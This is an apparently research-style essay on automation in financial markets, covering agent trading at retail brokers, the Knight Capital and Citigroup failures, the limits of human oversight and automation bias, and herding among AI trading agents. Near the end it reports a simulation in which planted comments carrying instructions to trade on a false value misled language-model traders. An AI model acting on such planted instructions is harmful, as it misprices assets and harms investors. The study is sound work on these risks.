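In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled the large majority of financial trades. By 2021, as Aquilina and colleagues note, trading in shares, futures, government bonds and currencies was almost entirely electronic. Electronic trading includes orders that a person types into a screen as well as those that a program sends at a rate of a thousand a second, so it is not the same as automated trading.

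Official estimates of the automated part are older and measure different things:

| Market | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| US shares | High-frequency traders usually put at half of volume or more | SEC, 2010 |
| US government bonds | Fast trading firms made more than half of trades on the electronic market between dealers | Five US authorities, 2015 |
| Currencies | Programs that carry out large orders handled 10% to 20% of trading for immediate delivery | A committee of central banks, 2020 |

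The currency figure leaves out the programs that banks and trading firms use to quote prices, so it understates automation. The bond figure covers only one part of the market, and pension funds and other investors mostly trade with dealers outside it. Even so, a large share of trading in the most active markets was clearly automated well before AI agents appeared.

It is less clear whether the race for speed put machines in charge of market making. High-frequency firms had taken over market making on most venues by the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Most of the fall in trading costs came earlier, between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when firms were replacing people but did not yet measure their advantage in microseconds. Automated market makers won business largely because they were cheaper. Speed helped them lower their prices,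 since a market maker that can cancel a stale quote sooner loses less to snipers. Competition removed people from market making, but it would probably have removed most of them even without a race to be first.

### When the New York floor closed

The New York Stock Exchange kept its trading floor long after most of its rivals had closed theirs. It closed the floor on 23 March 2020 because of Covid-19, and the closure gave economists a rare chance to see what a market loses when people leave its floor.

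By then, the number of floor brokers, who trade on behalf of clients, had fallen from about 2,000 a few decades earlier to a few hundred, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). About 80% of the exchange's volume was already electronic.

*Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, 2025) compared shares affected by the closure with similar unaffected shares. Without the floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Pricing errors, temporary departures of a share's price from its underlying value, rose by 2% to 6% (University at Buffalo, 2023).

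Roesch offered two explanations. Brokers on a floor pick up information that electronic systems do not carry, such as who seems anxious to sell. Clients can also give a broker some freedom in handling an order because they trust the broker's judgment. The floor reopened in two limited stages with different arrangements, and the economists used the differences to test the first explanation. They concluded that meeting in person helped valuable information spread.

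The closure happened during some of the most volatile weeks in the market's history, so comparing trading before and after it would prove little. The exchange's own researchers made that comparison and found that trading costs rose even though share prices were recovering, but their employer had an interest in showing that its floor was useful. The comparison with unaffected shares is much better evidence, though it assumes the pandemic hit both groups in the same way.

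Hu and Murphy (2020) found in *Vestigial Tails?* that when the floor shut, prices in the closing auction became more efficient and the exchange's forecasts of them became more accurate. The exchange's rules may explain this. Floor brokers normally have almost exclusive access to the auction in its last ten minutes, so everyone else has to commit earlier and with less information. Closing the floor removed both the brokers and this privilege. People on the floor could therefore have been improving prices during the rest of the day while the brokers' privilege made the close worse.

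The closure also did not remove everyone. Designated market makers, who have a duty to keep trading orderly in particular shares, kept working from other locations. The closure is therefore evidence about losing floor brokers and a shared room, but provides little evidence about a market with no people in it.

It does show why competition might remove people who are still useful. When a broker's knowledge makes prices more accurate, every investor benefits but only the broker's employer pays the salary, so firms may employ fewer brokers than would be best for the market as a whole. The brokers who remained in New York had a valuable privilege at the close, so their survival is weak evidence that people can compete successfully in an open market, and better evidence that an exchange can keep people in a market by writing rules that favour them.

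### Trades that people still negotiate

People have kept a role in large trades and in rarely traded securities without needing a privilege. Suppose a fund wants to sell 2 million shares at $20 in a company whose daily trading volume is only 500,000 shares. If other traders learn of the sale and the price drops 3% before the fund sells, the fund loses $1.2 million. A broker who spends the morning quietly finding one buyer for the whole block may prevent most of that loss, and being a second slower than a rival broker hardly matters.

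The same is true of a company bond that has not traded for weeks. There may be no waiting orders for a program to trade against, and the best guide to the bond's price may be a dealer who remembers which investors bought it last time. Electronic platforms took over small bond trades first, while dealers and investors still negotiate many of the largest trades by telephone or message.

In these deals, the first premise of the competition argument, that whoever acts first takes the whole reward, is false. Speed matters less than discretion and the other side's confidence that it is not being exploited. This keeps machines from replacing people just by being faster, but machines that are good at keeping secrets and finding buyers could still replace them.

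Traders do not expect to be replaced soon. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, St. Clair (2026) reported in November that traders cited the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. They know the work better than most forecasters, but few people predict that their own job is about to disappear. Developers may also find a way to stop agents from going rogue, while clients' wish to deal with a person may last longer.

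Banks give a different impression. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, July 2026) describes large US banks assigning agents to real jobs, including some in trading and treasury, the department that manages a bank's own cash. But an agent with a job in a trading department may not have the power to trade. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) warns that "agentic" has no clear definition, so readers should treat claims of adoption with caution. Depending on the bank, the word may describe a program that drafts a report or one that sends orders.

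### What surveys can and cannot count

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75% of financial firms in Britain said they were using AI. About 55% of the uses they reported involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous.

The 2% figure counts uses of AI, not decisions or money. A firm with 50 AI systems, one of which trades by itself, would report 2% even if that system sent nearly all of the firm's orders. Many ordinary trading algorithms would not appear in the figure, because they follow rules that programmers wrote and firms do not class them as AI. The survey is a reasonable baseline for how far firms trust newer systems, but it does not measure how much of the market runs without human approval.

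The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, looked at newer evidence in March 2026. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little sign that firms were using advanced AI, such as generative models or agents, for core trading and investment or for lending and insurance decisions. One of the main reasons was that firms found these systems too hard to interpret and predict, and judged that the risks of using them for important work outweighed the benefits.

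This counts against the strongest version of the competition argument. Any firm could have removed people in the hope of beating its rivals, but most held back because they expected mistakes to be expensive. Self-interest was enough to keep people involved, at least in decisions that did not depend on being first.

The committee did not expect this to last, because it thought adoption could speed up significantly as the technology improved and the balance of costs and benefits shifted. It also worried that firms deciding whether to use agents would ignore harm to others, such as more payments fraud or sharper market movements. The committee asked the Bank and the FCA to examine agents in payments and financial markets, and supported their plan to repeat the survey in 2026.

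AI has spread since then, but firms still seem reluctant to let it act alone. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reported at the end of November that nearly half of the firms surveyed had generative AI in everyday use but gave it little autonomy. This fits what the committee found in March, though firms answering such a survey decide for themselves what counts as autonomy.

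### Brokers open their doors to agents

Professional firms have been cautious, but some brokers have invited the public to go further. On 27 May 2026 Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account. The agents can choose shares and place orders without the customer approving each one.

Robinhood (2026) kept several limits:

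- The agent trades in a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there.
- The customer gets an alert after every trade and can follow the agent's activity in the app.
- A button disconnects the agent at any time.
- At first the agent could trade only shares.

An order sent to an exchange must also pass the automatic checks that the SEC has required of brokers since 2010. The customer is therefore on the loop, with a preset limit on the agent's spending. If the agent buys shares only with cash from the account, it cannot lose more than the customer deposited.

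The launch included a credit card for agents, and customers can require their own approval for every purchase made with it. For trades, Robinhood promised only that agents would show a preview of an order "when appropriate". Its disclosures also warn that automated strategies may move quickly and "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", so the disconnect button may not work fast enough. Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents, and InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026) notes that customers assume all the risk of their agents' orders.

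It is hard to say which broker moved first. Some had let customers connect their own trading programs for many years, and Alpaca, a broker aimed at software developers, released an official connection for AI models in 2025. Robinhood referred to the "workarounds" people were already using elsewhere. Offering ordinary customers agent trading as a finished product was newer. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro among the platforms with related services, and dates a similar launch by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to June. Robinhood later extended its service to options and then to cryptocurrencies.

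Two older brokers, Schwab and Morgan Stanley's E*TRADE, were not on that list. Crowdfund Insider attributes their absence to fear of risk and unanswered regulatory questions, but this is the outlet's interpretation, and the brokers may have had other reasons.

These brokers compete on convenience rather than speed. A language model can take seconds to decide on a trade, far too long to win a race to hit a stale quote. Brokers that offer the service hope to attract customers who want to save time and effort by handing over their trades. A broker that refuses to offer it faces the ordinary risk of losing business to a more convenient rival, which is much weaker pressure than a sniper faces, because a sniper earns nothing by coming second.

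So far, customers have moved little of their savings to agents. In October, Robinhood told investors that its agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to a transcript on a Chinese financial website, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). Customers had nearly $400 billion on the platform, so agents managed about $6 of every $10,000. A broker without such a service was not yet losing much. But Vlad Tenev, Robinhood's chief executive, said that use was accelerating, and customers could by then run an agent inside the app instead of connecting one from outside.

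Running agents in the app could affect who is responsible for them. In May, Robinhood could describe the agents as other companies' products that customers had chosen to connect. That position is harder to defend when the broker provides the agent as part of its own service.

### What members of Congress asked

In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter mainly about responsibility (*Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026). They asked 13 questions and requested written answers by 31 July (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026).

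The members asked whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies before the launch, and whether it had formally approved any of them. They also asked whether it had required or recommended limits on funding, positions and order size, or procedures for approving trades.

The letter also asked legal questions. Brokers must supervise trading, keep records and get customers a good price, and the letter asked whether any of these duties shrink when a customer uses an outside agent. It also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser. If neither the broker nor the developer is responsible for supervising the agent, only the customer is left to supervise it, and the customer may not be watching when it trades.

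The members also asked whether the SEC had studied the danger that agents trained on similar data would all trade the same way, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. They urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software.

The SEC could remove the competitive pressure between brokers with a common rule. For example, it could require them all to offer customers the option of approving each trade, as Robinhood does for credit card purchases. But customers would not have to use the option, and many would probably switch it off.

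### Which decisions have moved

Firms have automated some decisions almost completely and others hardly at all, and the reasons differ:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Main pressure to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Trade against or cancel a stale quote | Programs | Speed |
| Quote prices in a busy market | Programs, within limits people set | Speed and cost |
| Split a large order into small ones | Programs that people select | Cost |
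| Price a large block or a rarely traded bond | People, often with software | Cost, but weak |
| Choose investments at a professional firm | Mostly people | Cost, held back by fear of errors |
| Choose investments for a small account | Mostly people, with a few agents | Convenience |
| Approve an algorithm and set its limits | People | Cost, resisted by regulation |

Only the top two rows fit the race model closely. In the lower rows, a firm that keeps people pays somewhat more or offers a less convenient service, and it may be able to continue that way for years. Critch and Hendrycks expect competition to remove people from decisions throughout the economy, but that prediction depends on these smaller disadvantages adding up. Market making supports their view, because lower costs alone would probably have displaced most human market makers. The professional firms that were still holding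 back from autonomous AI in 2026 are evidence against it, though this example is recent.

Supervisors could find out which example is more typical by asking firms what share of their orders, by value, no person had approved, either individually or as part of a larger plan. If firms counted sales that a manager approved as a whole separately from trades that a program both chose and carried out, supervisors would see how far automation has spread from carrying out trades to choosing them.

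The figures would also have to cover firms that kept their reviewers. If those firms lose customers or close more often than similar firms that dropped the reviews, competition is removing people, as predicted. Schwab and E*TRADE could provide an early test if they keep holding back, because brokers publish how much money customers bring in and take out. Researchers would need to separate the effect of agents from everything else that attracts customers, and at $250 million the effect is still too small to find.

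Nobody has measured how long firms test a program before using it, although this may be where competition weakens human control most. European rules already require firms to keep records of their testing. A regulator could use these records to compare testing times between products where races are common and products where races are rare, and to check whether the times have shortened over the years.

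The first large loss caused by customers' agents would also test the argument that competition removes people. Brokers might respond by requiring approval for bigger trades. If they kept that requirement for several years without losing many customers, that would show that firms can resist competitive pressure. If one broker dropped it to win business and the others soon followed, the argument would apply well beyond trades completed in microseconds.

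## Whether people who are present stop failures in time

Trading firms still employ people to watch their automated systems, and many of those people can stop an order. This does little good if they notice a fault only after the firm has lost money. Regulators have published detailed accounts of two failures that happened while staff were at their desks, one at Knight Capital in the United States and one at Citigroup in London.

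### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained a program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the program.

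In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders that reached the eighth server started Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. By then Knight had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million on these positions.

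| When | Chance to stop the failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Retest Power Peg after moving its counter | Nobody did |
| Late July 2012 | Have a second technician check all eight servers | Knight did not require a check |
| From 8:01 a.m. | Read 97 automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Nobody acted on them |
| From 9:30 | Automatically compare orders leaving the router with those entering it | Knight had no such control |
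| From 9:30 | Enforce a $2 million limit on the account where the stray trades collected | The limit could not block orders |
| Soon after 9:30 | Senior staff watch the risk screen | They saw the positions growing but could not quickly trace them |
| Before about 10:15 | Technology staff repair the router while it trades | They removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which started Power Peg there too |
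| About 10:15 | Stop the router's orders | Staff did, after about 45 minutes |

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Staff had almost an hour and a half to act on them before the market opened, so slow human reactions do not explain why they missed this chance.

People had a much harder job after the market opened. The risk screen gave no alarms and did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight was adding an average of about $2.5 million of unwanted positions a second, so an automatic block at $2 million could have stopped the router before anyone could read the screen.

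### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The Citigroup trader who mistakenly created a $444 billion order meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the trader typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the box for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684. A price feed was down, so the field the trader used to check the total multiplied the units by −1 instead of by their price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

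| Time | Person or machine | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8:54 | Trader checks the total | The missing price hid the error, though other fields displayed the true value |
| 8:56 | Pop-up with 711 warnings | Trader overrode every warning that allowed it |
| 8:56 | Fixed limits in the order system | Blocked $248 billion |
| 8:56 | Final confirmation box with a total of about $196 billion | Trader clicked "OK" |
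| 8:56 | First checks in the trading system | Rejected $7 billion, because of missing data and closed markets |
| 8:56 to 9:10 | Four automatic controls in the trading system | Suspended orders worth $163 billion |
| From 8:56 | Desk covering for colleagues on leave | Received 284 alerts about large orders and escalated none |
| 9:10:30 | Trader | Cancelled what remained |
| 9:31 | Separate monitoring team | Emailed the covering desk, 20 minutes too late |

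Machines stopped about 94% of the order by value, and the trader stopped most of the rest. But $1.4 billion still traded, enough to move prices on a quiet bank holiday. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million. A fixed limit on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the London desk had none.

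The pop-up displayed 18 warnings at a time, so the trader would have had to scroll through about 40 screens to read them all. The most useful warning, about the total size of the basket, was at the bottom and reported only that the system could not find the total. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of large banks, adds that a trader involved in an earlier mistake had described such pop-ups as frequent. In August 2020 Citigroup's own auditors had warned that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode warnings.

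While the order was trading, the covering desk phoned colleagues and read the newswires to find out why the market was falling. The trader discovered the cause partly by chance, at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The trader expected the risk screen to show a positive position of about $1.1 billion but found a negative one of $800 million that was growing quickly. Cancelling the order then took several attempts and more than three minutes.

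### Failures that people did stop

A year earlier, in May 2021, Citigroup staff had stopped a runaway algorithm by hand. A software bug had disabled the control that catches duplicate orders, and the bank's system was sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same share. According to the PRA, the bank's monitoring missed this because the alarm should have come from the disabled control. The exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m. Citigroup's technology staff got approval from the trading desk and cancelled the original client order, which ended all the others by 2:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second that takes about half an hour, so the fault had probably run for 12 minutes before the exchange noticed.

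People can also catch errors by looking at results instead of approving each step. In April 2024 a Citigroup employee entered a $280 payment on a backup screen that filled the amount box with 15 zeros, and forgot to delete them. A second employee, assigned to check the payment, missed the mistake, and the bank credited a client with $81 trillion. A third employee noticed 90 minutes later that the bank's balances looked wrong (*Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, The Irish Times, 2025). No money left the bank. Citigroup had ten such near misses of at least $1 billion that year and 13 the year before.

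The public learned of these near misses from a leaked internal report, because banks do not have to report them to regulators. The May 2021 case became public only because the PRA was investigating a worse one. The public record therefore understates how often people stop errors in time. If a bank's staff catch 95 of 100 large errors, outsiders may hear only about the five they missed.

Small failures of trading algorithms are more common than enforcement cases suggest. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 firms and specialists. Among those interviewed, two-thirds of the firms trading with their own money and every exchange had seen at least one algorithm run out of control. One firm had a second runaway algorithm because a programmer introduced a bug while fixing the first. Few of the firms suffered a loss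 like Knight's, so somebody or something must have stopped most of the failures early. The interviews do not establish how often it was a person.

### What experiments have found

Experiments avoid this distortion because researchers plant the faults and can count the ones people miss. People get worse at finding something as it becomes rarer. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

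People are less likely to catch a machine's rare mistakes when the machine is dependable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while a program monitored the engines. They caught about a third of the faults the program missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem ten years earlier. Automation leaves people to deal with unexpected faults while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled enough to do so.

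The same thing seems to happen with AI agents. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and passed the check but contained a hidden defect in two. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

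Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found it. Advanced programmers found 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

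A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came directly after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so it may exaggerate how fast vigilance fades. Still, staying vigilant was probably easier in the study than on a trading desk, because participants had nothing else to watch and hidden defects appeared in a third of the tasks, far more often than a trading desk meets a runaway algorithm.

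These studies test whether people notice a fault when nothing warns them. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, more often tests whether people follow bad advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified something, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time, and cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did so 3.9% of the time. Algorithm aversion, or reluctance to follow a machine, was much more common in both groups, at about 45%. These results suggest that people often trust or distrust machines at the wrong moment, rather than simply obeying them.

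People are also less likely to catch errors when doing so takes more effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. Citigroup's pop-up also made checking more work than proceeding, since the trader could override the warnings with a click but had to scroll through dozens of screens to read them.

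The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on realistic tasks. This suggests that a trader with a career at risk should do better than a paid online worker, but the Citigroup trader was also an expert and still clicked past a total of $196 billion.

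### Rules that rely on a reviewer

Governments often respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policies. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stressed that officials could use their discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human involvement.

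Green finds little evidence that any of these approaches works. An agency can get around the first by adding someone who approves every decision. Discretion helps only if people know when the algorithm is wrong, and they usually don't. Police in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges overrule algorithms that recommend releasing defendants before trial, but this has led to more detention and often to harsher treatment of Black defendants. No policy defined meaningful oversight, and explaining an algorithm's output to people can make them trust its mistakes more. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

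He also argues that such policies make bad systems look safe. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than its staff and then answer critics by pointing to the staff who check it. Green would instead require an agency to justify its choice of algorithm in writing, with evidence that it suits the task and that people can oversee it, and to win public approval before using it.

Much of his evidence concerns predictions about people, where a reviewer may never learn the right answer. A runaway trading system is easier to judge, because an order for $444 billion is plainly wrong, but his demand for evidence still applies to finance. Airports test their screeners by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images, and a bank could test a monitoring desk by planting false orders that cannot reach the market. A desk that misses most of them is not a control, even if the bank's policy lists it as one.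 In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms saw traditional ways of checking models coming under strain.

### What a person needs in order to intervene

A person can step in usefully only if they have enough time, a clear signal, the authority to act, a safe state to return the system to, and practice. These conditions were present to very different degrees in the three trading failures.

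| Condition | Knight, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 | Citigroup, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Yes before the opening, very little after it | Some, because the algorithm spread its sales over the day | Yes |
| Clear signal | No, only unread emails and a screen without limits | No, 711 warnings at once | Yes, from the exchange |
| Authority to act | Unclear, with no rule on when to disconnect | Yes, for the trader | Yes, once the trading desk agreed |
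| Safe state | No, billions of dollars of unwanted positions | Partly, with $1.4 billion already sold | Cancelling one order ended the rest |
| Practice | No procedure for such an incident | Several attempts to cancel | Staff knew which order to cancel |

Lack of time was not the main obstacle in any of these cases, so the argument that markets are too fast for people does not explain them. At Knight, and at Citigroup in 2022, people had many minutes to prevent some or all of the loss but spent them looking at the wrong thing. These cases also give little reason to rely on human monitoring, because more time would not have made the warnings any clearer.

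Adding warnings can make them less effective. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests for approval wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests saving experts' attention for the few decisions that need it and then asking them a question, such as what evidence would change their mind. For a trader, a simpler version might work better. If Citigroup's confirmation box had required the trader to type in the order's value, the 58 million the trader intended would not have matched the 196 billion in the order.

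Staff need drills because real failures are rare, but drills can go wrong. After a weekend recovery test in October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks began Monday using leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the SEC. Knight fixed that fault without asking what else might send mistaken orders.

### Pressing the kill switch

Pressing a kill switch takes only a moment, so the delay comes from deciding whether to press it. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for each minute that its router ran. Suppose an unnecessary stop would have cost $1 million in lost business, an invented figure, and that staff could have found out whether the failure was real by waiting one minute. If *p* is the chance that the failure is real, waiting costs *p* × $10 million on average and stopping at once costs (1 − *p*) × $1 million. Stopping is cheaper whenever *p* is above one in eleven.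 Staff should therefore stop a system long before they are sure what is wrong with it. Knight's technology team instead searched for the cause while the orders continued.

Few employees will act on a one-in-eleven chance of being right if their manager blames them for the ten times they are wrong. They need a rule that requires them to stop the system when a position reaches a certain size. But a program can usually apply such a rule faster than a person can. That leaves the person to stop failures that no one thought to write a rule for.

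Stopping can also be unsafe, because some firms need to keep trading to limit their risk. Citigroup's order was meant to reduce the risk from a client trade that had given it about $1.1 billion of exposure to share prices. If someone had stopped all of the desk's trading and left the bank with that full exposure, a 1% fall in prices would have cost it about $11 million. A firm that sells options must likewise keep buying or selling shares as prices move to stay protected.

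Switching off all of Knight would also have removed the quotes of a firm involved in a tenth of US share trading. But its mistaken orders were doing damage too. In 37 stocks, they made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. A switch for the faulty router alone would have stopped those orders and let the rest of the firm keep trading.

The best kill switch is usually the narrowest one that works. In 2021, Citigroup's staff cancelled a single client order without having to stop anything else, because they knew which order was responsible. Knight's staff could not tell where their positions were coming from. A firm without that knowledge has to choose between stopping everything and letting the fault run. The firm also needs a system separate from the faulty one to sell what it has bought by mistake.

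### Who takes the blame

Holding a named person responsible can help even if that person cannot react quickly. The threat of personal blame influences decisions that managers make days or years before a failure, such as whether to require a second check of new code or how many people to put on the monitoring desk during a bank holiday.

Making someone responsible for a check does not guarantee that they will do it. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the yearly certificate that the SEC requires of brokers, but it confirmed only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Eight senior employees had signed similar wording in a report to the chief executive, and nobody noticed the mistake. The SEC (2013) settled its case against the firm for $12 million, less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

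The opposite danger is that the person nearest the machine is blamed for other people's failures. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. Green, who cites her work, gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

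British regulators avoided this at Citigroup. They treated the trader's typing error as the immediate cause but fined the bank a total of £61.6 million for missing limits, a badly designed pop-up and poor monitoring. The bank's managers, unlike the trader, had the power to give the London desk the limit that New York had used for nine years. Firms can apply the same test when deciding whom to name. Whoever sets the limits and staffs the desk should answer for those decisions, and the person at the screen should answer only for ignoring a clear alarm that they had the authority to act on.

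## Whether AI agents will spread machine speed to slower decisions

The failures at Knight Capital and Citigroup happened in share markets, where brokers must check orders automatically and exchanges can pause trading. Much of finance lacks such safeguards, partly because it has always been slow. Selling a block of company bonds can take a morning, and approving a business loan can take weeks. If AI agents speed up such decisions, they may do so where no automatic checks or pauses exist.

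On 30 June 2026, at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra, Portugal, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned that the speed and automation of busy markets "may migrate to less liquid asset classes", meaning assets that are hard to sell quickly without lowering the price. Circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in those markets. He presented this as a bad scenario rather than a forecast.

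A circuit breaker would be hard to apply to company bonds, for example, because investors mostly trade them with separate dealers. No operator can stop the whole market, and if one dealer stops trading, sellers can call another. A firm's own kill switch should still work, so the warning applies mainly to market-wide halts.

Slow markets also limit how quickly investors can get out. Some property funds make investors wait months for their money, and the sale of a corporate loan can take weeks to complete. An agent can decide to leave in a second, but leaving can still take weeks or months. The danger is greatest at institutions such as banks, where customers can withdraw their money at once but the institution cannot sell its assets as quickly.

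Adrian also said that generative AI lets firms write, test, launch and drop trading strategies sooner. The people who approve new algorithms would then have more to approve in less time, even if each algorithm traded slowly.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. Government insurance covers deposits only up to $250,000, which left about 94% of the bank's deposits uninsured. Many customers shared the same venture capital investors, some of whom urged them to withdraw their money. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, about a quarter of all deposits, and requests waiting the next morning would have brought the total to about 85%. At Washington Mutual, the largest US bank ever to fail, customers took ten days in 2008 to withdraw $16.7 billion.

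Supervisors were slow to act. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, they had 31 unresolved criticisms of Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. In November 2022 they planned to lower the bank's rating for managing interest-rate risk, the source of its losses, but they had not done so when it failed four months later. The bank was slow too, and had never tested its procedure for borrowing from the Federal Reserve.

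Officials could have done little on 9 March even if they had reacted faster. They had months of warning and used them badly, much as Knight's staff ignored emails that arrived before the market opened. The run shows that a bank can now fail before its supervisors finish a routine decision, but making that decision on time would help more than reacting faster once a run begins.

The timing also helped, because regulators closed the bank on a Friday and had the weekend to choose a response. On Sunday evening they guaranteed all its deposits and announced a lending programme for other banks. The weekend worked like a long circuit breaker, but a company could tell an AI agent to watch for bad news about its bank and move its cash at any hour. The Federal Reserve's FedNow service, which opened in July 2023, already lets participating banks send payments day and night, with a cap on each payment.

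AI agents would shorten the hours it takes a finance director to hear a rumour about a bank, call a colleague and decide whether to withdraw the company's money. They would also withdraw money for customers who never heard the rumour, and a bank in trouble needs those customers' deposits to stay open.

How AI agents behave in a run may depend on how they learned. For the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Kartik Anand and colleagues had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a simulated fund, a setup that also fits bank runs. Programs that learned by trial and error all withdrew, even when the fund was sound, because during training staying had sometimes earned them nothing while leaving always paid a little. Language models never withdrew from a sound fund. But when the fund's condition was middling, identical models with the same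 instructions made different choices because they made different predictions about what the others would do.

### Agents that react alike

Herding does not require traders to copy one another. Agents built on similar models may simply read the same news in the same way. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents may not help. They split each agent's trade into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance *σ*² and an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of their average across *N* agents is:

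(1 − *ρ*) × *σ*² / *N* + *ρ* × *σ*²

As agents join, the part divided by *N* shrinks because independent errors cancel out, while the other part stays the same. When the researchers gave seven language models 64 trading situations, *σ*² was 0.021 and the constant part was 0.010, so *ρ* was about 0.48. The average of a hundred such agents would have a variance of about 0.0101, roughly the same as the average of two independent agents.

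Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, whether or not the same company made both. This is a problem for supervisors who hope that having several suppliers will provide variety. But the evidence is weaker than 21 pairs would suggest, because the pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six of them.

Acting alike is useful when the agents are right. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, and the price stayed closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every agent eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only language models trading, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the error with random traders. The test was harsh because the comments included instructions to trade on the lower figure. People given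 the same instructions might have done no better.

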